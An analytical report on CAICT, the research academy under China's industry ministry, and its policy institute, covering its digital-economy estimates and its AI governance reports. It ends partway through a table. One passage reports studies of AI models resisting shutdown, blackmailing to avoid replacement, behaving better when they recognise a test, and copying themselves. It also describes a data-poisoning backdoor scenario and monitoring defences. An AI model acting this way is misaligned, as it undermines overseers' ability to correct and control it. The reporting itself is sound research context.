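# The CAICT Policy and Economics Research Institute and its reports on AI governance and the digital economy

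## What is the institute, and how does it advise the Chinese government?

The Policy and Economics Research Institute (政策与经济研究所) is a unit of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) that studies the policy, economics and law of digital technology. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates China's telecommunications networks and runs much of the country's industrial policy. The institute publishes some reports under its own name, for instance on the digital provisions of trade agreements. CAICT as a whole publishes many more, including regular estimates of the size of China's digital economy and studies of how to govern artificial intelligence.

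### From telecoms research to policy advice

The academy dates from 1957, according to its own description, published by GSA, a trade association of mobile-network suppliers. It was previously called the China Academy of Telecommunication Research, or CATR. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018) notes that people in the industry still sometimes used that name in 2018. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy. A biography on the website of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also uses the old name. It describes the engineer Yu Xiaohui, who later became the academy's president, as chief engineer of "CATR of MIIT".

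CAICT's *产品服务导册* ("guide to products and services"), a customer brochure from July 2021, describes the academy as a research institution directly under MIIT. The Chinese term for such a body is 事业单位, usually translated as "public institution". Public institutions are state organisations, such as hospitals, universities and laboratories, that provide services and generally lack the powers of a government department. CAICT can therefore help to write a rule, but a ministry or a higher body has to issue it.

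Policy research is only part of CAICT's work. The brochure lists 38 lines of business, from 5G and satellites to smart cities and fraud prevention, and in most of them CAICT offers some mix of technical trials, testing and certification, consulting, and shared data platforms. For AI, it offers to evaluate systems for trustworthiness, draft standards, and do policy research and industrial planning. Some of the listed platforms are government tools, such as MIIT's system for sharing information on cyber threats, a system for checking the registration details of telephone subscribers, and a national service for people who want to refuse marketing calls.

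CAICT combined these activities in its work on 5G. In 2013 MIIT, the science ministry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, set up a group to promote the technology. CAICT led the group. It built a trial network and tested equipment on it. DigiChina described the academy as a key technical certifier in the trials, whose third phase ended in mid-2018. Meanwhile, CAICT was selling research on 5G policy and advice on 5G industrial planning.

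MIIT still works this way. In September 2026 a similar group for optical networks announced its formation at a trade exhibition in Beijing. CAICT had led the preparations under the guidance of an MIIT department, according to *推进新一代通信网建设，多家通信运营商发声* (Zhu, 2026). The group's members include the three big telephone operators and the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. One of its tasks is to agree on a single technical route for the Chinese industry.

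### The institute within the academy

The Policy and Economics Research Institute is one of several research institutes within CAICT. Chinese news outlets shorten its name to 政经所. In September 2025 it issued CAICT's *全球数字经贸规则年度观察报告（2025年）* (2025), an annual review of digital trade rules, the clauses in trade agreements that deal with data flows, source code and electronic commerce. It released the next edition on 23 September 2026 at a forum on digital trade law, according to Securities Times's *中国信通院政经所发布《全球数字经贸规则年度观察报告（2026年）》*.

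That same month the institute published a report on digital inclusion in the age of AI, which Yicai summarises in *中国信通院政经所发布《数字包容发展研究报告（2026年）》* (2026). Large models have approached or passed human baselines on tests of mathematical reasoning and doctoral-level science. The institute expects AI to be a larger shock to inclusive development than earlier technologies were, because it acts on human cognition itself, spreads faster and reaches into more areas of life. The report starts from technical evidence but addresses a question of social policy, which seems to be the institute's usual focus.

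The other institutes have their own specialities, but these overlap. The AI Research Institute publishes separately on AI risk. The Cloud Computing and Digitalisation Institute released a 2026 report on the economics of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to meter their services, according to a Securities Times headline (*中国信通院云计算与数字化研究所发布《词元（Token）经济发展研究报告（2026年）》*). That subject might seem to belong to the policy and economics institute.

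It is also unclear whether the Internet Law Research Center belongs to the institute, though its subject falls within the institute's field. DigiChina calls the center a subordinate arm of CAICT, and the author's note in *Caict*, a page from the bookseller Porchlight Books, also places it under CAICT. Neither mentions the institute, so it is safer to describe the center as part of CAICT.

### How the advice reaches ministries

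Advice can begin as a commissioned study. CAICT offers consulting to companies and to governments at every level, and its 2021 list of consulting subjects includes digital economy strategy, AI policy, and rules on monopoly and unfair competition. The academy says it has done overall smart city planning for Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Xiongan, the new city south of Beijing.

The next step is drafting, and here CAICT has published a count. In the 2021 brochure it credits itself with "lead drafting support" (牵头支撑起草) for 129 government documents since 2013:

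| Level | Issuing body | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| National | State Council (China's cabinet) | 9 |
| National | General offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council | 8 |
| Ministry | Several ministries jointly | 49 |
| Ministry | Ministries on their own | 63 |

That makes 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents, or roughly fifteen a year. If the count is right, CAICT is routinely involved in writing Chinese digital policy, but the figures are the academy's own, from a brochure meant to win business. CAICT names some of the policies it supported, such as the State Council's plan for AI and its guidelines on the industrial internet, but gives no full list that an outsider could check. It also doesn't define "lead support", which could mean writing a complete first draft or coordinating the background research while officials wrote the text. The count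 covers the whole academy, with no separate figure for the institute, and many of the policies CAICT names concern engineering subjects, such as the move to a new generation of internet addresses.

DigiChina reported that CAICT experts contributed to major policy initiatives and laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. It did not identify the experts or the clauses they worked on, so their participation is better documented than their influence. Senior CAICT staff also speak at industry conferences and write articles and editorials that, in DigiChina's reading, convey MIIT's view of an industry or a technology. Companies can learn from these articles what the ministry is thinking before or after a rule appears.

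Standards committees are another channel. CAICT experts sit on important working groups of TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. A standard can settle what a broadly worded law requires in practice, so helping to write standards may matter as much as helping to write the law. The academy also has a role in enforcing the Cybersecurity Law, to which its experts had earlier contributed. DigiChina listed it among the technical organisations certified to take part in security reviews of network products, a key component of the law.

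Ministries other than MIIT also use the academy. In the brochure, CAICT lists the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and algorithms, among the bodies it serves, along with the NDRC and the science ministry. It also reports supporting the central bank's committee on financial technology and departments of the securities and banking regulators, and it hosts a laboratory on intelligent medical devices for the drug regulator. Most of this information comes from CAICT itself. The evidence for the 5G group is stronger because DigiChina independently describes it as a joint creation of MIIT, the NDRC and the science ministry. CAICT does not specify which of its institutes did the work in any of these cases.

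### Who wrote a given report

The institute and the academy share a publisher, so a report's cover is the first place to check who produced it. The September 2025 report on trade rules has the institute's full name on the cover, so it counts as the institute's work. A December 2024 report on AI risk has the AI Research Institute's name. The latest report on the digital economy, CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), published in March 2026, has only the academy's name.

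Even the trade rules report, which names the institute on its cover, has a copyright notice that assigns the rights to CAICT and specifies "China Academy of Information and Communications Technology" as the source to cite when quoting the text. Journalists and scholars who follow that instruction will credit the institute's work only to CAICT, and people who read it second-hand can't tell that the institute produced it.

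CAICT's *Collection of 2023 white papers* lists 22 titles, also without naming an institute. Several of them, on global digital governance, digital consumer protection and data as an economic input, look like the work of a policy and economics institute, as does an older series on internet law. But the cover of CAICT's *互联网法律白皮书（2018年）* (2018), a review of the year's internet legislation in China and abroad, carries only the academy's name. The institute, the Internet Law Research Center or a team drawn from several places may have written it.

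A workable rule is to credit the institute only with reports that have its name on the cover, or that a news report of the launch identifies as its publications. Launch reports are weaker evidence than the cover, but they are usually specific. Everything else is credited to CAICT, even when the subject fits the institute's work. This rule will sometimes deny the institute credit for its own work, but crediting it with too much would be worse, because the academy's whole output, and its 129 documents, would then be treated as evidence of one institute's influence.

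### What it means to belong to a ministry

The obvious benefit is access, as Yu Xiaohui's career shows. *中国信通院院长余晓晖：从单点技术应用向全链条生态融合是亚太地区数智化发展的趋势* (Liu and Dan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Yu, still the academy's president, presented a collection of case studies at a meeting of Asia-Pacific governments that MIIT hosted in Chengdu. On 20 September the State Council made him a vice minister of MIIT, according to Xinhua's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026). CNR's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026) gives his earlier posts as president and deputy Party secretary of CAICT. Within days he gave the opening address, as vice minister, at the exhibition where the academy's new optical network group made its debut. One of the ministry's leaders therefore knows the academy's staff and methods from the inside, which few outside think tanks could match, though this doesn't prove that CAICT shaped any particular rule.

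The academy's ties to MIIT limit its independence. DigiChina argued in 2018 that the academy's white papers on subjects such as big data, blockchain and AI safety gave substantial technical detail, but were also "an effort by MIIT to assert a role" in those technologies while other centres of power in the party-state were setting their own standards and strategy. DigiChina's profile is brief and doesn't examine a specific case, so this is an informed interpretation more than a demonstrated fact. It is plausible, though, because a ministry that wants to regulate a new field benefits when its own research body publishes the first detailed study of it.

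By 2021, CAICT was advertising its services to the CAC, the NDRC and the science ministry, which are among the agencies MIIT might compete with. The rivalry may have been milder than DigiChina suggested, or supplying research to these agencies may be a way for MIIT's academy to stay involved in their fields. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

The institute's dependence also shows in how its reports open. The preface to the 2026 digital economy report begins with a decision of the Party's Central Committee on integrating the digital and the "real" economy, and the 2018 white paper on internet law begins with the two most recent Party congresses at the time. Each report takes its goal from the leadership and then describes China's progress towards it. Such reports can be frank about obstacles and provide useful detail, but they are unlikely to question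 the goal.

CAICT also faces pressure from industry. It advises the government on rules, tests companies' products, and sells those companies consulting and certification, including for their legal compliance management. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, notes that CAICT has run third-party AI evaluations since 2018 and manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies and universities. The survey adds that companies probably take part in the evaluations largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps sell a product. These ties give CAICT knowledge of the industry that a ministry would otherwise find hard to get, but they also give it paying customers with an interest in the rules it helps draft. CAICT does not break this business down by institute, so it is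 unknown how much this pressure affects the Policy and Economics Research Institute.

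## How does it measure the digital economy, and what do the figures mean?

CAICT has published estimates of China's digital economy for eleven years running, under the academy's name rather than the institute's. The latest edition, from March 2026, puts the digital economy at 59.2 trillion yuan in 2024, or 43.8% of GDP. It grew by 9.69% that year before adjusting for inflation, 5.5 percentage points faster than GDP. China's statistics bureau puts the "core industries" of the digital economy at about a tenth of GDP in the same year. CAICT's figure is higher because it adds an estimate of what digital technology contributes to every other industry, and that estimate makes up most of the total.

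### What goes into the total

CAICT divides the digital economy into four parts. Digital industrialisation (数字产业化) means the information and communications industries, which are electronics manufacturing, telecoms, software and internet services. Industrial digitalisation (产业数字化) is the extra output and efficiency that other industries gain from digital technology, for instance when a steelworks installs software that cuts waste. Digital governance is the use of digital technology in government and public services. Turning data into value (数据价值化) covers activities such as collecting, pricing, trading and protecting data.

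In 2017 the framework had only the two industrial parts. CAICT added governance in 2019 and data in 2020. CAICT's *Digital Economy Development in China (2020)* (2020), an English edition of the annual report, explains the additions in Marxist terms, saying that digital governance changes the relations of production and that data joins land, labour and capital as a factor of production.

Adding governance and data did not change the total. In an annex to the 2020 edition, CAICT explains that it counts only digital industrialisation and industrial digitalisation, because it lacks the data and accounting methods to measure the rest. It put these at 7.1 and 28.8 trillion yuan respectively for 2019. In CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告 (2023 年)* (2023), the two still make up the whole total, at 18.3% and 81.7%.

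### How CAICT estimates the digital part of other industries

CAICT measures digital industrialisation, the easier part to measure, by adding up the value added of the relevant industries as recorded in the national accounts. Value added is their revenue minus what they spend on inputs from other firms.

No company's accounts show how much of its output it owes to computers, so industrial digitalisation needs a model. CAICT uses growth accounting, a standard method that divides the growth of output among the things that went into producing it. It splits the economy into 139 industries and estimates the inputs for each province. In words, the equation is:

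growth in output = growth in technology + (a × growth in ICT capital) + (b × growth in other capital) + (c × growth in labour) + (d × growth in purchased inputs)

ICT capital is the stock of computers, communications equipment and software. Each weight is that input's share of the value of output, and the four weights add up to one. If ICT capital has a weight of 5% and grows by 20% in a year, the method attributes one percentage point of output growth to it. This is correct only under the assumptions CAICT states, that markets are perfectly competitive and that doubling all the inputs doubles the output.

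CAICT estimates the stock of ICT capital by adding up past investment and reducing it for age, using the formula (T − x) / (T − 0.8x), where x is the age of the equipment and T its maximum life. Computers have an expected life of four years and a maximum of six, so a three-year-old computer keeps 83% of its original productive capacity and a five-year-old one keeps half. CAICT also adjusts for equipment that companies retire early.

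To estimate ICT capital, CAICT uses an American depreciation rate for computers. It also has no Chinese price index for ICT investment, so it assumes that ICT prices in China move relative to other investment prices as they do in the United States. If Chinese ICT prices fell more slowly than that, the same spending bought less equipment than CAICT calculates, and its estimate of ICT capital is too high.

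The last step is the hardest to follow because the annex equates the stock of ICT capital with "the scale of industry digitization" without showing how CAICT converts a stock of equipment into a year's output. CAICT also fills gaps in the data with statistical predictions and adjusts outliers in at least fourteen province-level regions. An outsider could not reproduce the total from this description. It is reasonable to assume that CAICT still works this way, but the March 2026 edition has no methodological annex to confirm it.

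### From 59.2 trillion yuan to a tenth of GDP

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) gives the official figure for the core industries, which is 14.0891 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5% of GDP. These industries include makers of digital products, software and telecoms firms, and businesses that depend entirely on digital technology or data, but not factories that merely use software.

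CAICT's 2024 figure exceeds the official one by 45.1 trillion yuan (59.2 − 14.1). If the total still divides as it did in the 2023 edition, about 10.8 trillion yuan of it is digital industrialisation and 48.4 trillion is industrial digitalisation. Industrial digitalisation would then account for the whole gap, and it would exceed the gap by about 3.3 trillion yuan because the bureau's core is somewhat wider than CAICT's digital industrialisation.

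The March 2026 edition also reports that digital industries had 35.5 trillion yuan of income in 2024. This is revenue, so dividing it by the digital economy's 59.2 trillion yuan of value added would overstate their share, at 60%. Revenue counts the same chip once when the chipmaker sells it and again in the price of the phone, while value added counts it only once. In 2023, the core industries of the digital economy had revenue of 48.45 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China unveils data on core industries of digital economy of 2023* (2024). Their value added was 12.7555 trillion, about a quarter of that, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of Digital Economy* (2025).

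In the preface to the March 2026 edition, CAICT says that its estimates, unless marked otherwise, are purely academic research and do not represent official government statistics. People who quote the 43.8% as China's official figure are therefore misdescribing it.

### The dispute over the broad measure

Other Chinese bodies also publish broad totals, and they differ a lot:

| Estimate | Year | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
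|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, broad | 2024 | 59.2 | 43.8% |
| National Data Administration, broad | 2025 | 49 | about 35% |
| Peking University HSBC think tank, broad | 2025 | 34.4 | 24.5% |
| National Bureau of Statistics, core industries | 2024 | 14.1 | 10.5% |

The National Data Administration, the government agency in charge of data policy, now has its own broad figure for the digital economy. *China's digital push accelerates* (Li, 2026) reports this figure, which is about 10 trillion yuan below CAICT's even though it is for a later year. In August 2025, the agency's head forecast 49 trillion yuan and said that the forecast used a "new" basis of calculation, according to Huanqiu's *国家数据局：正在部署一批数据产业集聚区建设试点* (2025). The lower figure therefore does not show that the digital economy shrank.

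The think tank's estimate shows more clearly where the disagreement lies, because it has the same two parts as CAICT's. Zou (2026), in *The Impact of China's Digital Economy Development on Value-Added Tax*, puts digital industrialisation at 15.9 trillion yuan in 2025, which is more than CAICT's method would suggest. But Zou's figure for industrial digitalisation, which has to be estimated with a model, is only 18.5 trillion. CAICT's figure for the same concept a year earlier was roughly 48 trillion, more than two and a half times as large.

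Agreement between published totals can also mislead. CAICT's *中国数字经济发展报告 (2022 年)* (2022) put the digital economy at 45.5 trillion yuan in 2021, or 39.8% of GDP. Four months later, Xinhua's *China's digital economy hits 45 trln yuan* (2022) reported the same two figures from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies. The academy probably just used CAICT's figures, in which case the match is not independent support for them.

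Foreign economists have been wary of reading the total as a sign of how advanced China is. Zhang and Chen (2019), in the IMF working paper *China's Digital Economy*, found that the economy had digitalised rapidly but was still less digital on average than advanced economies. *How big is China's digital economy*, a paper for an IMF forum, reached a similar view of China's position relative to the rich countries of the OECD and called internationally consistent measurement an "urgent task" for Chinese statisticians. These findings show that a country can have a digital economy that makes up a large share of GDP on a broad definition and still be only fairly ordinary in its level of digitalisation, though they don't show that CAICT's arithmetic is wrong.

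There is still a good case for measuring broadly. Digital technology is what economists call a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and much of its value appears in industries that don't produce it. Measuring electricity only by power companies' sales would miss most of what it did for factories. The narrow measure similarly misses the value digital technology creates in other industries, a serious omission for a government whose policy is to get factories, farms and shops to adopt digital tools. CAICT also notes that the G20 included its method in a toolkit for measuring the digital economy.

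The same broad share can describe very different economies. In Beijing, the digital economy made up 46.4% of the city's GDP in 2025 and the core industries 29.3%, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Value Added in Digital Economy Exceeds 2.4 Trillion Yuan in 2025* (2026). The city's broad share is close to CAICT's figure for the whole country, but its core share is almost three times the national one. The broad measure is best read alongside the core figure, as a rough estimate of how far digital technology has spread.

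### Does digital productivity steady the economy?

In the March 2026 edition, CAICT argues that digitalisation makes growth steadier, and calls digital gains in productivity a "stabiliser". It estimates that digital gains in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, contributed 23.75% of growth in 2024, up from 22.07% in 2023.

As evidence, it compares the contribution of digital productivity with nominal GDP growth from 2013 to 2024. Their standard deviations, which measure how widely the yearly values spread, differ only slightly, at 2.35% and 2.82%. CAICT then divides each standard deviation by the average of its series to get the coefficient of variation. This gives a much wider gap, with 0.11 for digital productivity's contribution and 0.36 for GDP growth.

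The gap widens mostly because the two series have different averages, which the published figures put at about 21% for the digital contribution and about 8% for GDP growth. The coefficient of variation for GDP growth is 3.3 times that for the digital contribution, but the standard deviation is only 1.2 times as large. In fairness to CAICT, the digital series rose from 16.30% in 2013, and this rise adds to its standard deviation, so the year-to-year swings may be smaller than 2.35% suggests.

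Even a steady share of growth would not stabilise the economy, because the digital contribution would rise and fall with total growth. If digital productivity always supplied a fifth of growth, it would supply two points when growth was 10% and less than one when growth was 4%. To cushion a slowdown, the contribution in percentage points has to hold up while the rest of growth falls. CAICT cites 2024, when the digital share rose and nominal growth slowed by 0.7 points. But multiplying the shares by nominal growth of roughly 4.9% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024 gives contributions of 1.1 and 1.0 points, a slight fall.

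Zou's results also make it doubtful that digital productivity is growing faster than before. The value that Zou attributes to higher productivity grew by 16.3% a year from 2004 to 2019, but by only 6.1% a year from 2020 to 2025. Over the later period, the value from digital equipment replacing workers and other inputs grew about twice as fast. Zou compares this to the Solow paradox, the observation that computers can spread through an economy without much effect on productivity.

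### Does digital investment raise profits?

CAICT also compares company profits across 42 sectors, which it sorts into three groups by how much digital input they use. In 2023, profits were 18.27% of costs in the highly digital sectors, 7.30% in the moderately digital ones and 9.14% in the least digital.

So the middle group did worse than the bottom one. CAICT attributes this to the many producers of primary goods in the two lower groups, such as coal mines, oil fields and farms, whose profits depend on world prices. Without them, the moderately digital sectors are ahead of the least digital, at 5.62% against 4.67%, as CAICT's argument requires. Excluding them is sensible, since high coal prices have nothing to do with software. But the result now depends on that exclusion, and the gap is about one percentage point.

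The top group, which includes finance, scientific research, telecoms equipment and even public administration, is also hard to interpret. Banks can be very profitable for reasons that have little to do with their computers, and profitable sectors can afford to buy more technology. A comparison between sectors can't separate these explanations from the effect of the technology itself. Following similar companies before and after they invested would be better evidence.

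CAICT also estimates that each 1% increase in digital investment goes with a 9.17% fall in the cost ratio (direct costs as a share of revenue) and a 6.71% rise in the profit rate. These effects seem far too large. In CAICT's own forecast, digital capital per worker grows by 11.53% a year, or about 55% over four years, but the cost ratio falls only from 84.23% in 2023 to 83.24% in 2027. The two calculations use different measures of investment, and "1%" may mean one percentage point of a sector's inputs. Even so, the estimate is not good evidence that a company would save 9% by spending 1% more on software.

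The pattern in the breakdown by type of cost is more believable. CAICT finds the largest savings in production and the smallest in finance and sales. It also admits, in a report that otherwise promotes digitalisation, that the savings are shrinking. Before 2020, a 1% increase in digital investment went with a 2.33% fall in production costs; from 2021 the fall was 1.53%. CAICT says this is because companies made the easy improvements first and now face continuing bills for software, data management and training.

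### Comparing countries

CAICT's Global Digital Economy reports extend the comparison beyond China. Such rankings depend heavily on how the digital economy is defined. *Digital Economy Report 2019*, by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, put China's digital economy at 6% of GDP on a narrow definition and 30% on a broad one, according to *中国互联网络发展状况2013-2018(英文)*, an overview of the Chinese internet. The first figure was a third above the world average of 4.5%, and the second was nearly double the average of 15.5%.

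A broad ranking would be fair only if statisticians in every country had similarly detailed industry data and treated prices and depreciation the same way. Otherwise, a country might look more digital only because its model produces higher estimates. Large economies also rank near the top by total value, so the share of GDP and the size of the core industries are better guides to how digital a country is.

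Physical measures avoid some of these problems but also need care. CAICT ranks China seventh in the world for cross-border data flows in 2024, behind Germany, the United States, France and Singapore among others, at 113,026.5 gigabits (about 113 terabits) per second. This is a rate, not the total data sent over a year. It is close to the 110.4 terabits per second that the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives for China's international internet bandwidth. CAICT's ranking may therefore reflect the capacity of each country's connections more than the amount of data that crosses them, and it doesn't measure the data's value.

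### Data and platforms

Data is one of the four parts of CAICT's framework, and the 2020 edition includes it in a theoretical equation for output, alongside labour, land and capital. But the equation CAICT uses for the actual estimate has no term for data. Data often has no price to record, because many users can share the same dataset at once and much data is never sold.

CAICT's proposals on data as a factor of production are meant to create a market for data. In the March 2026 edition, CAICT recommends a single national system for registering property rights in data, so that one registration is valid nationwide. It also wants standards for who may trade, and protection from liability for some mistakes, to encourage organisations to share data. Registration would help buyers, who can't tell from a copied file whether the seller had the right to sell it. It would not settle what the data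 is worth, or who should share in the proceeds when thousands of people generated it.

CAICT mostly wants to help internet platforms grow. It recommends supporting their role in innovation, employment and international competition, and describes a supervision system that combines credit records, targeted checks and special enforcement campaigns. Figures from the National Data Administration show the competition problem. At the end of 2024, China had 23 platforms worth more than $10 billion each. In the first three quarters of that year, the big e-commerce platforms' revenue grew by 30% to 150% in businesses outside their main field, compared with about 10% in their main business. A regulator that looked only at a platform's share of its original market would miss this expansion.

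Zou would go further and make platforms put data collection, algorithms and the sale of data products into separate subsidiaries. The aim is to tax data, because some stages of its collection and processing now escape value-added tax. Separate accounts would also help competition regulators by showing what a platform charges its own businesses for data that rivals may be unable to buy.

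## What do CAICT's AI governance reports recommend, and have they shaped Chinese rules?

CAICT's AI governance reports mainly advise companies on managing the risks of their own systems. CAICT supports this advice by writing standards and running tests, where its influence is easy to document. The evidence that it shaped binding rules, such as the Generative AI Measures of 2023, is much weaker. The Policy and Economics Research Institute's role is even harder to establish because its name is not on the main reports of 2021 and 2026 or the risk report of December 2024.

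### From principles to company procedures

The series began with a white paper on AI governance in 2020. In 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com, wrote the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. They treated stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues. They recommended wider use of federated learning, which lets several organisations train a model without pooling their data, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide individual records. They also called for more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

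Similar principles were common outside China. CAICT and JD cited the G20's 2019 AI principles, and MacroPolo noted the resemblance in the title of its 2021 paper, *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's*. CAICT's influence is therefore hard to trace, because the drafters of a later Chinese rule requiring fairness or transparency could have taken the idea from CAICT, the G20 or many other places.

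In December 2024 CAICT published a Blue Book on AI governance. The bibliography of ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* lists MIIT as the author and CAICT as the publisher. This entry is weak evidence of who wrote the book, but it shows how readers abroad can come to attribute CAICT's work to the ministry. CAICT later used the Blue Book and the 2021 white paper as a basis for its summary of what policy requires of industry.

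The same month, CAICT's AI Research Institute (2024) published *人工智能风险治理报告（2024年）* ("AI risk governance report"), which turned the principles into a procedure for companies. The report separates risks inside a system, such as poisoned training data, unexplainable algorithms and insecure software, from risks that arise in use, such as privacy leaks, fraud, disinformation, job losses, rising energy consumption and help with weapons.

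The AI Research Institute recommends that companies be the main actors in AI governance because laws take too long to write, AI products cross borders, and a single product can combine the work of many firms. It divides the duties between technology providers, who build models and infrastructure, and application providers, who adapt the models and must monitor them in use. It asks the government for local experiments with new rules, a national risk database, and a grading standard that accounts for both the technology and the setting in which people use it.

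### The four steps, applied to poisoned data

The procedure has four steps: system governance, risk identification, risk assessment and response. Suppose a bank buys customer-service transcripts to train a chatbot, and someone has planted examples in them so that a certain phrase makes the chatbot recommend a fraudulent investment.

*System governance* comes before anyone suspects a problem. The bank sets up a team with legal and technical staff, trains its other employees, and checks the company that supplies the transcripts. The contract states who is responsible for the data's quality.

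*Identification* is the search for the planted examples. Software scans the transcripts for anomalies. A red team attacks the chatbot with the kinds of phrases that often trigger hidden behaviour, while a blue team defends it and checks the training data with tools and by hand. The bank also collects complaints from users, because tests miss many new attacks.

In the *assessment*, the bank estimates how likely the attack is and the financial loss, reputational damage, compensation and legal penalties it would cause. It then compares this risk with the level it is willing to accept. A risk far above that level gets high priority, one near it medium, and one far below it low.

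The *response* depends on the risk's priority and the cost of a remedy. If the bank can't find the planted examples, it should postpone or cancel the launch. If it can, it removes them, retrains the chatbot and filters its inputs and outputs. The AI Research Institute also allows companies to insure against risks that would cost a lot of money but do little social harm, and to accept small risks while monitoring them. After the repair, the bank measures the remaining risk and decides again whether to launch.

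This is ordinary risk management, similar to the American and international frameworks that the AI Research Institute cites. It suits the bank, which has good reason to set a strict limit because it would lose money and customers if its chatbot promoted a fraud. But the procedure also lets a developer largely decide how much risk is acceptable, within any legal limits, even though the developer might bear very little of the harm if its model helped a stranger make a weapon. The AI Research Institute proposes a government grading standard that could narrow this discretion, but the proposal contains no thresholds.

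### What the January 2026 report adds

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* ("AI safety governance research report") (CAICT, 2026) organises AI safety governance into "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the stages of development, deployment and use.

| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Set limits on acceptable risk; assess the effects on people and society when a project begins | Filter training data; train the model to refuse harmful requests; test it for errors and deception |
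| Deployment | Test the settings, added data and filters before launch; prefer local installation in sensitive fields | Audit code; scan for vulnerabilities; block dangerous inputs and restrict what AI agents may do |
| Use | Complete the required security assessment and filing; label AI-generated content | Control access; add watermarks; detect deepfakes; monitor incidents |

Above the individual company, CAICT wants shared safety tests, public commitments and a system for exchanging information about vulnerabilities.

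The new report is more specific than its predecessor about particular industries. In coal mines, for example, it describes scheduling systems in which the model must give its confidence and the main reasons for a decision, and the decision is then checked against a separate set of safety rules. It also recommends that companies watch for emotional dependence on chatbots by monitoring how long people use them and how emotionally involved they become, and change the chatbot's behaviour if they see warning signs. CAICT does not discuss how a company could do this without collecting even more intimate data about its users.

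CAICT acknowledges several obstacles. A company that builds on someone else's model often can't see the model's training data or parameters, so it can only add filters afterwards. In large firms, one department usually handles AI safety and has trouble directing the lawyers, engineers and IT staff whose help it needs. The AI Research Institute's tests found hallucinations, or invented content, in more than 10% of outputs from language models and more than 30% from models that also handle images or other media. CAICT gives no details of these tests in the report, so the percentages are hard to compare with anyone else's.

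The acknowledgements list Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu among those that provided guidance and support, so some of the companies with the most at stake in AI regulation contributed to the academy's account of good practice.

### Loss of control and other severe risks

Most of the recommendations still concern content, data, software security and discrimination, but severe risks now get more attention. In 2021 CAICT and JD only advised caution about general AI. In 2024 the AI Research Institute listed the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the threats to humanity. Its discussion of loss of control relied mostly on foreign declarations and expert papers.

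By January 2026, CAICT was citing an experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, even after being told to allow it. It also cited a test scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid replacement in 84% of runs, and research in which some models behaved more safely when they recognised a test. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* ("AI industry development report"), from the same month, presents "frontier" risks alongside "real" ones such as hallucination. It also cites a Fudan University study in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves.

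The proposed remedies follow from these findings. Developers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it can't behave well only during tests. They can disguise a test of dangerous abilities as a routine task. They can also monitor a model's written reasoning along with its answers. These suggestions come from current safety research, and CAICT presents them as voluntary examples for companies to follow.

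More seriously, the 2024 procedure depends on estimating probabilities. In the 2026 report, CAICT concedes that the probability of events such as AI's use in biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. A company therefore can't reliably rank the worst risks by the method that the academy's own AI Research Institute recommended. One alternative is to set capability thresholds in advance, for instance by agreeing not to release a model that could substantially help a novice make a weapon. CAICT describes foreign companies' use of such thresholds and tells Chinese developers to define their own risk criteria, but it does not propose a capability level at which they must stop.

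CAICT's account of foreign practice is also unreliable in places. The AI Research Institute wrote that OpenAI's o1 model posed the "highest" level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium", which was the highest rating it had given any model so far but not the top of its scale. The 2026 report lists four risk areas and four risk levels for the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but these come from the first version.

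CAICT also tests AI models and is a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names CAICT among the members that have done substantial work on evaluation. The members test for risks ranging from whether a model damages China's national image to whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the tests' quality is sometimes unclear. CAICT's own safety benchmark initially covered prohibited content, data leaks and social ethics, and a 2025 revision added a category for frontier risks.

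### Where CAICT has a documented role

The clearest case of influence is an industry standard on how organisations should manage AI risk, covering their structure, procedures and controls. CAICT says it led the proposal. The industry development report lists the project as 2024-1353T-YD, so it was officially part of the standards programme. The standard's subject closely matches that of the AI Research Institute's risk report, and CAICT's documented work on both explains the similarity. Industry standards in China are recommendations, so companies need not follow them unless a contract or another rule requires it.

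CAICT also drafted a set of AI Safety Commitments, which it released in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. Eighteen of them had published information about their practices in July 2025, with 43 examples of measures such as safety teams, red-team tests and emergency plans. This shows that CAICT can get large companies to adopt its vocabulary and disclose something about their work. The disclosures are weaker evidence that the companies became safer, since the companies chose what to disclose. CAICT itself suggests independent testing to verify such disclosures.

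### The Generative AI Measures

The Generative AI Measures are a harder test of influence, because they bind companies. The CAC published a draft in April 2023 and the final text in July. The final version was considerably easier on developers:

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
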